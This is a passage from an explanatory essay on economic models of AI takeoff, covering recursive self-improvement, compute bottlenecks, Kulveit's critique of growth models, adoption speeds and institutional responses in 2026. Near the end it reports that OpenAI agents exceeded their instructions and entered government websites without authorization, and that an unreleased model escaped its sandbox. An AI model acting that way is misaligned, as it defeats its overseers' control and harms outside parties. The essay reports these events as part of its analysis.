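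Those guesses can also become more pessimistic, as when AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Neither model can produce such a fall. Davidson's spending path only rises. In *GATE*, investors know the future by default, and even with uncertainty switched on, events can make them more optimistic but never less. In Epoch AI's example, they start by assigning a 50 percent chance to AI never doing more than half of all tasks. When AI passes that point, they drop this scenario and become more confident in the others.

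A slump would probably delay takeoff without preventing it. In Davidson's simple calculation, rising spending on chips accounts for about a quarter of the growth in effective compute once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. If that spending stopped growing, takeoff would last about ten years instead of eight. The delay would be longer if companies also cut research on chips and algorithms.

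Spending has also been growing much faster than Davidson assumed. Windfall Trust cites estimates that the five companies will spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. If their spending grew from its 2025 level at Davidson's pace, doubling every three years, it would reach about $600 billion in 2027. Actual spending in 2027 could therefore be 45 percent below the estimate and still match Davidson's pace in dollars, though not necessarily in computing power, since part of the increase may reflect higher prices for memory and other parts.

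The same shortfall is a much bigger problem for *GATE*, because its early growth depends on investment that never happened. Its first two modules don't require a planner, so a forecaster could replace the planner's choices with actual spending, including any slump, and keep the rest of the model. Automation would then start later than in the default run, and its timing would depend mainly on the uncertain function that maps effective compute to automated tasks.

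## When AI does AI research

*GATE* leaves out the speedup AI could bring to research. If AI systems did AI research, each improvement in their software would give a laboratory more or better researchers to find the next one. Writers on AI call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion, and a software-only explosion if it needs no extra chips. Whether the loop runs away or dies out depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Models of AI research usually give each a constant value.

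### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the pace of technical progress that a given amount of research produces. A common version for AI software is

$$g=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where A is the efficiency of algorithms, g is its growth rate, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. Lambda (λ) is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Beta (β) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If beta is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

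With human researchers, growth slows unless laboratories keep hiring. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller.

The table assumes that lambda is 0.7 and that software first doubles in efficiency in six months.

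| | AI researchers, β = 0.5 | AI researchers, β = 0.9 | Fixed human team, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer | 41% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months | 11 years |
| First ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10 years | 37 years |
| First twenty doublings | 3.6 years | 50 years | over 1,000 years |

In the accelerating case, all the doublings after the twentieth would together take less than three months. With *GATE*'s ceiling on algorithmic efficiency, though, the process would stop after about 13 doublings, or a little over three years. Even in the fading case, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in ten years.

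Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which case currently applies. They split the loop into three steps and multiplied the strengths of those steps together. If the product is above one, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

- The return to research is the ratio of lambda to beta. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
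- Better algorithms make AI more capable. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.
- More capable AI adds to research effort. Given the other two numbers, each point on the index would have to add at least 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues had only rough evidence for the last step, which is how much a higher index score raises productivity. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. In February 2025 the gain had been close to zero, and the index for Anthropic's models has risen 16 points since then, so productivity grew about 9 percent per point. From this they conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

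This conclusion could easily be wrong. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and that change alone would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But they think the engineers exaggerated. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey they cite, would mean only about 4 percent a point. The average also doesn't show any recent change. If half the fourfold gain came from the last four points, the return on those points was already above the 15 percent threshold.

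### Thinking and experiments

The discussion so far has treated research as a single input. But AI researchers spend much of their effort on experiments, training a model with a new method to see whether the method works better. Experiments need chips, and better software doesn't create more chips. The disputed parameter is the elasticity of substitution between research labor, human or AI, and computing power for experiments.

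The CES formula from the drafting and checking example also applies here, with thinking in place of drafting and experiments in place of checking. The table assumes that labor and computing each initially account for half of research spending, and that AI multiplies labor by a thousand while the computing for experiments stays the same.

| Sigma | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
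|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 330 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for a software-only explosion. If sigma is above one, lambda only has to exceed beta, as before. If sigma is exactly one, lambda times labor's share of research spending has to exceed beta. In the accelerating case above, labor's share would have to exceed 71 percent. If sigma is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if beta is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. But then a fixed team of people would produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

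The amount of research a lab gets from a thousand times the labor changes gradually as sigma passes one, even though the condition changes abruptly there. At a sigma of 0.9, the lab gets half as much research as it would at 1. For forecasts of the first few years, sigma's distance from one therefore matters more than which side of one it falls on.

### Why the same data gave two answers

Whitfill and Wu were also the first to try to estimate sigma for AI research. They collected figures on headcount, pay, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024, and the regressions use 27 yearly observations. They estimated sigma from how much more computing per employee firms used when pay rose relative to the price of computing.

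Their baseline estimate of sigma is 2.58, which makes labor an excellent substitute for computing. Because a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models of its day, they also measured experiments in units of that size, and sigma came out at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If sigma is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

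The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. The laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on computing. Measured per calculation, computing took this larger share while getting much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, which makes it a substitute for researchers. But the biggest training runs grew even faster than calculations got cheaper. If a calculation costs a tenth as much and a training run needs a thousand times as many, a full-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much. Measured per experiment, computing therefore took a larger share while getting more expensive, which makes it a complement to researchers.

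Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing for research, so they took a report that OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the low estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the very close fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for 2024, with 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The error matters only if its size changed over time, since a ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the estimates.

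The high estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, and to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they use only data from 2020 onward. Staff and computing power have both been growing two- or threefold a year at the leading laboratories, so we have hardly any experience of one growing a thousandfold while the other stays constant.

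### Whether computing has to be the limit

Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, has argued that a shortage of computing need not prevent a software explosion. One argument for this view is that good researchers learn more from each experiment, because they can choose better ideas to test, design tests more carefully and try things out on small models. If a team can predict what happens at full size from a run a thousandth as large, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves both sigma and the explosion condition unchanged. The outcome would change if AI kept getting better at such predictions.

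Even if sigma is below one, the ceiling may be high enough to allow a great deal of progress before research reaches it, as with the 512-fold limit when sigma is 0.9. But a high ceiling doesn't make progress self-sustaining. A laboratory that suddenly gains a thousand times the labor makes one large burst of progress, and then growth slows as ideas become harder to find.

AI could also increase the stock of chips by helping to design them and build factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software feedback loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgments, not estimates from data. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because building factories takes time.

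Skeptics reply that small experiments can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the best ideas would then look unimpressive in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. This is a more serious problem than slow research, because it applies even to a laboratory that already has the best ideas.

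A second reply is that efficient algorithms don't make full-sized experiments more plentiful. They get more out of research chips and the largest training run alike, so the standard for a full-sized experiment rises too. AI researchers also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Presumably the company finds AI labor worth the computing it uses, but as that share grows, it takes more computing away from experiments.

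I would put more weight on the skeptics' evidence about scale than on either estimate of sigma. But that evidence is about improvements that people found, and AI might search for ideas that are easier to test on small models.

### Coding and research judgment

The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, combines these pieces into one forecast in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding, then automates research judgment, and then enters an intelligence explosion. Computing power and coding labor from people and AI determine how many experiments a laboratory can run. Research judgment, which the group calls taste, determines how much the laboratory learns from each experiment. The resulting progress in algorithms makes AI better at both coding and research judgment.

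The distinction between coding ability and research judgment matters because they have different limits. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and has enough chips for 200. Unlimited coding can then at most double its progress. If AI also chose experiments that were three times as informative, progress would be six times as fast on the same chips. The model's forecasts of fast progress therefore depend heavily on how good AI's judgment becomes.

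Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64 percent of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But choosing a better next step in most cases is a much smaller improvement than learning three times as much from every experiment.

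The model sets the growth of computing power and human staff in advance, so neither responds to what AI achieves, and it keeps the elasticity between coding and computing constant. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The date moved that far even though the end point stayed the same, which suggests that the timing depends heavily on the period of partial automation.

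METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers a check on the AI Futures Model's structure. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and requires neither full automation of coding nor superhuman judgment. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. In both models, very powerful AI could arrive in the early 2030s. However, both extend recent growth in computing power, so their agreement doesn't show that the forecast would hold if investment slumped.

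### From faster software to a faster economy

Explosive progress in software would not necessarily lead to explosive economic growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the connection with a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

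Two feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. For its growth rate to stay constant, a technology that has become twice as good must also improve by twice as much each year. Suppose that doubling the quality of software raises software's yearly improvement by 74 percent and that of chips by 23 percent, and that doubling the quality of chips raises chips' yearly improvement by 74 percent and that of software by 23 percent. If only software gets better, its yearly improvement less than doubles each time its quality doubles, so its growth slows. If both technologies double in quality, each improves by 1.74 × 1.23 = 2.14 times as much a year, so growth accelerates.

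In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, so automating AI research is nearly enough to produce infinite growth in their model. But they assume full automation of that research, and the six years don't include the time it takes to get there. Trammell and Korinek conclude, more cautiously, that automating research would speed up the economy's transformation but might not produce it by itself, whereas automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own.

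Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. A formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why. If AI can do a fraction α of research tasks, L people do the rest and computing power is unlimited, research capacity can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where sigma is now the elasticity between research tasks. At a sigma of 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the capacity of the human team when AI does 90 percent of tasks, and 10,000 times when it does 99 percent. Each time the human share halves, the ceiling quadruples. If the share keeps halving quickly, research never runs into the ceiling, but if automation stalls at 99 percent, the ceiling stays where it is. The argument also covers only work that people still do. Automating a researcher's thinking doesn't remove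 the need for chips to test the result.

Even if algorithms improve faster, the rest of the economy may not grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that raise output. Improvements to algorithms are easy to check automatically, unlike much other work, so AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper without becoming much better at tasks such as managing a building site. Takeoff models that use one number for AI's ability rule this out by assumption. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but they don't forecast its effect on GDP.

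### Bottlenecks in other research

Most research is not about AI, and much of it requires laboratories, instruments or patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones asks how much AI could speed up progress in any field with a fixed research budget. He divides research into tasks that people do and tasks that machines do. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (sigma) is 0.5, and machines do half of all tasks and account for a third of research spending.

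| Change in AI | Initial rate of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| Infinitely productive at all the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| Machines take over all human tasks, with today's productivity | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive, and takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive, and takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

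Large gains require machines both to take over more tasks and to become more productive, because either change alone achieves little. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks people now do, however productive it was. If it took over 80 percent, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive. Jones therefore expects much larger gains in mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, than in drug development or particle physics.

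Jones's sigma of 0.5 comes partly from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It compared research teams with different members, so it measured how well one person's strengths make up for another's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of telescope time. He also holds prices and the research budget fixed, and the multiples describe only the initial jump. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate falls back afterward unless AI or funding keeps improving.

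In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's work. Hall adds that the respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

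A low elasticity between ideas and experiments would produce a growing backlog, but the backlog doesn't show how low the elasticity is. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year may learn more by testing the best 20 of 100 than the best 20 of 40, even though this leaves a longer backlog. The gain depends on the quality of the extra ideas and on how well scientists choose among them. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth testing. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to pursue safer projects, which would reduce the benefit of having more to choose from. Records of how often tested hypotheses succeed, and how much the successes matter, would be better evidence about the elasticity than the backlog's length.

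## Laws, markets and politics that stay the same

Models of AI research usually let a laboratory use a new AI system as soon as it works. This simplifies the technology, but it also assumes that no government will legally require the laboratory to wait. Growth models contain many such assumptions about laws, markets and politics. They are harder to notice than a value of sigma because economists tend to state them in a stock phrase or not at all.

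Korinek and colleagues warn more openly than most that their scenarios omit "catastrophic risks, political economy considerations, business cycles, and possible financial market disruptions", and that any of these could be important. The omission is largest in their extreme scenario. By 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34 percent higher. The model includes no strikes, votes or new laws in response, and AI keeps spreading at the pace the researchers chose at the start.

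### Where institutions enter the equations

| Assumption | What it does in the model | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Markets are competitive | Prices fall to the level of costs | AI companies keep more of the savings |
| Property is secure | Investors expect to keep their returns | Investment falls, and computing power grows more slowly |
| Taxes and benefits stay the same | Households and investors face steady incentives | Investment and human incomes could rise or fall |
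| The law permits deployment | Machines take over tasks once they are cheaper | Automation slows down |
| People own the capital | All income ends up with people | Output can grow without making people richer |

Competition mainly affects who gains. Suppose a worker does a task for $10 and AI can do it for $2. If several companies sell the AI, they undercut each other until the price is close to $2, and customers spend the savings on other things. If only one company sells it, that company can charge $9.99. Firms still replace the worker and the economy still saves about $8 of resources, but nearly all of it becomes the company's profit. A forecast that assumes competition could therefore get GDP nearly right while badly misestimating the labor share.

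The security of property rights affects how fast AI develops. Investors who want a 5 percent return would pay $20 million for a stake in an AI company that pays $1 million a year indefinitely. If they also see a 5 percent chance each year that the government will seize the stake, they would pay only $10 million. Korinek and colleagues assume that a given rental price always attracts the same amount of capital. A greater risk of seizure would reduce the amount of capital at every price, which no value of the capital supply elasticity can represent.

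Who owns capital matters more in models that cover longer periods. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls toward zero, so people would have to live on what they own or on what a government gives them. The equations behind this result don't determine who will own the capital.

### Kulveit's criticism

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) argues that unstated assumptions of this kind make most economic models of AGI irrelevant or misleading. A model reduces a complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks economists usually get the mathematics right, and that the hard part is choosing which features of the world to keep. Economists developed their usual choices for an economy run by people, where they mostly made sense.

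Several of those choices may not suit an economy with AGI. Standard models separate capital, which people own and accumulate, from labor, which learns, makes decisions and can't be owned. An AI system could be owned and accumulated like capital, but also learn and make decisions like labor. Market models require a definite number of competitors, but one AI system can run as multiple copies, which can split or merge. Models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living with much more capable AI to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what they want just by explaining the consequences.

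Kulveit's most concrete example is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. Some economists conclude that people will always have paid work. But if the surgeon could cheaply make a copy of herself to do the typing, the secretary could earn no more than the cost of the copy. Kulveit notes that the principle is consistent with wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage. At that level, even a small cost of working with people would leave them with no work. Restrepo's model has the same limit on wages, which stays high while computing power is scarce, so Kulveit's argument is much stronger for the distant future than for 2030.

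Kulveit also calculates that if a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This treats the assumptions as independent. If all ten depended on a single question, such as whether people keep control of AI, the probability would be 60 percent. Kulveit also points out that some of the assumptions economists combine may conflict with each other, which would lower the probability. The calculation is a good reason to list assumptions, but the 0.6 percent isn't an estimate of how often economists are right.

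### Replies to Kulveit

In the comments on Kulveit's essay, a sympathetic reader asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail. The reader thought that explosive growth and a falling labor share would still occur even if AI systems became consumers or influenced what people want. Kulveit named Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu's paper and one in a hundred for Trammell's essay. He didn't derive these figures, and he referred readers to analyses by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the details.

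Another reply was that most of the objections to Trammell reduce to two: AI may not do what people want, and law, democracy or markets may break down. On this view a short disclaimer is enough, and the results are still useful for working out what would happen if those institutions survived. Kulveit partly agrees, since his essay approves of narrow models that state clearly where they apply. But he doubts that these two objections cover everything. He imagines a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests all its income. The AI does what the founder asked and no institution collapses, yet none of the income reaches people. If many foundations worked this way, people could end up owning almost nothing.

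Kulveit's criticism matters more for some conclusions than for others. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate hardly depends on whether AI systems can own property. If it turns out to be far too low, that will probably be because AI affected much more than 4.6 percent of tasks. Trammell's essay concerns who will own wealth over a century, so property law and human control are central to it. The GDP forecasts fall in between, because the investment behind them depends on secure property.

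Removing an assumption doesn't always show which way a forecast should move. Kulveit suggests that AI could make trade almost frictionless. One commenter expects more friction because AI makes fraud easier, and cites a simulated business contest in which a rival asked Claude Opus 4.6 for good suppliers and it sent the contact details of scammers. An economist in the same discussion said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so small changes to established ones are much easier to publish, which helps the standard assumptions survive. If the economist is right, an assumption's popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

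### When institutions no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automation would change the institutions that growth models hold fixed. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Governments also need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff their offices. If AI met these needs, governments would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labor-replacing AI would weaken society's incentive to care about people.

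The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and GDP without AI would be 100.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132 |
| Labor share | 60% | 45% |
| Tax from labor | 18 | 17.8 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 10.9 |
| Labor's part of all tax | 75% | 62% |

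The government collects about a fifth more tax, and all of the increase comes from capital. Workers still pay most of the tax, so even in this scenario the government could not ignore them in 2030. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies mainly to later decades, when labor's share could approach zero.

Kulveit and colleagues draw some of their evidence from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. Such states often respond less to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore last for some time after the original reason for them has gone. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order, which oil money never did.

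Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on them. A growth model that includes a generous transfer would miss this, because it treats the transfer as fixed even though each new government could reverse it.

The effect on growth could be positive or negative. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people but few equivalents when they use AI, which speeds up automation. But students and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If AI then arrives later than expected, there will be fewer skilled workers for the tasks left to people, and this shortage will hold back output more than the models imply. Output could also keep growing while an ever larger share of it goes to running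 AI systems, in which case GDP would be a poor guide to how well people live.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a fixed-structure assumption in this argument too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society moves toward disaster without serious opposition. But people who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organize, and governments may change course before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies will use their growing wealth to overcome it. Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong each side would be. Jedlička wants more possible futures to be considered, and offers historical cases as illustrations rather than as a basis for forecasts.

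### Institutions as a brake on adoption

Other writers expect existing institutions to slow AI down for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy slowly. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of a product that uses it, the decision to use the product, and the product's spread through society. Progress in the laboratory speeds up only part of this process.

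Safety rules are one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, largely because newer ones are harder to check. Inadequate checking can be dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

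Habits and organizations also limit how much AI is used. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI often can't remove the obstacles, because they lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay does obvious harm.

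These limits correspond to the lag between what AI can do and what firms use it for. *GATE* and Davidson's model set this lag to zero. In the simplified version of *GATE*, spreading two years' worth of automation over 15 years cut annual growth from 23 percent to 2.8 percent.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganize a company or obtain a license. Slow adoption could therefore delay the economic benefits of AI without delaying the catastrophic risks that growth models leave out. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan also says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, makes the future unlike the past.

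### Whether past adoption speeds will last

Forecasts of AI based on the history of electricity assume that people adopt new technologies no faster now than they did then. Epoch AI found in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that people have adopted new technologies faster over time, and AI faster than most. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet.

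Narayanan and Kapoor object that these figures count people who have tried a product, not how much they use it. Trying a chatbot is also free, whereas buying a computer was expensive. Recent surveys partly support them. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62 percent of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 16 percent of the population, used it every day. Still, nearly 90 percent of users used it every week, so most were doing more than trying it out.

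Suppose AI does no tasks today but suddenly becomes able to do many, and each year firms close a fixed share of the gap between what AI can do and what they use it for. The table shows how many years pass before AI does 30 percent of tasks.

| Part of the gap closed each year | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 4 years |
| 30% | 3 years | 1 year |

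More capable AI shortens the wait even if firms adopt it no faster, because they have more useful things to adopt. This reasoning probably overstates the benefit, since the additional tasks AI can do may be riskier or more heavily regulated. But it shows why past decades of slow adoption don't guarantee the same for a much more capable technology.

AI could also speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a company's systems. But it can't remove legal barriers such as medical licensing, and a political backlash could make adoption slower than it was for electricity. Past adoption speeds are therefore a reasonable starting point for hospitals and courts, but a weaker one for software companies, which face few rules about using AI in their own work.

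Narayanan and Kapoor now say much the same about institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as "fixed points". For example, if AI finds drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they want to ask whether the trials could be faster. A forecaster who treats the current length of trials as permanent assumes nobody will shorten them, even when the reward for doing so is much larger than before.

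### How institutions responded in 2026

In the United States, institutions were reacting to AI in autumn 2026, well before it had transformed the economy. In November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the resistance began with the construction of AI's infrastructure rather than with job losses.

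In a takeoff model, such votes raise the cost of adding computing power and slow the growth of effective compute. How much they delay automation depends on whether they remove compute once or keep slowing its growth. If effective compute triples every year, as in Davidson's simple calculation, and local bans permanently remove a fifth of it, growth makes up the loss in about ten weeks. If the bans instead reduced growth from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the ten-thousandfold increase that Davidson associates with takeoff would take ten years instead of a little over eight. The actual effect will be smaller if companies build elsewhere, and the votes alone don't show how many will.

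In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after its AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. The company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The earlier pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources from training to safety.

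The September pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, so by itself it could delay OpenAI's progress by about 11 days at most. It briefly lowered one input to takeoff models, the growth of training compute. The shift of resources to safety lowers another input, the amount of research on making AI more capable, and could last longer. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", which lengthens the lag between capability and use. If every new model needed an extra three months of safety work, the economy would be affected more than by the pause, although AI would still improve on schedule in the laboratory.

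In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a more systematic delay. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026).

The wait would add a lag to the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Research would continue with the previous model, so the time lost depends on how much the new one would speed up research. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the laboratory would lose ten days of a 60-day wait, because it could have done the same work in 50. If the new model would double the speed of research, it would lose 30. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI contributes little to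 research and more effect during an intelligence explosion.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. Waiting 60 days after each new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down to give safety work time to catch up, and hoped for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposal would not gain that much time.

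The estimate holds the companies' behavior fixed. A laboratory that must wait after each major model might release many small improvements instead, or put more effort into research that doesn't need the newest model. Either would shorten the delay. The delay could also grow if a regulator found serious problems during the wait and extended it.

Foreign competition limits how long such a delay can last. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If a Chinese laboratory were nine months behind, even an indefinite American pause would delay a given capability by nine months at most, unless China slowed down too. *GATE*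 can't represent this problem, because a single planner makes the decisions for the whole world.

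## One model with one assumption changed at a time

The assumptions discussed so far come from different models, each built on a different view of what AI will do, so their effects are hard to compare. Korinek and colleagues built a model whose inputs anyone can change separately. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026 with an online tool for running it. The model's three scenarios are illustrations, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them.

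### Five inputs and three scenarios

The model splits each task into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance. Five inputs describe AI:

- the share of tasks it affects, weighted by what employers pay for them
- the fraction of instances of those tasks where people actually use it
- the productivity gain on each of those instances
- the automation share, the part of AI's work that machines do alone instead of helping a worker
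- the reinstatement ratio (rho) of new labor tasks to automated ones

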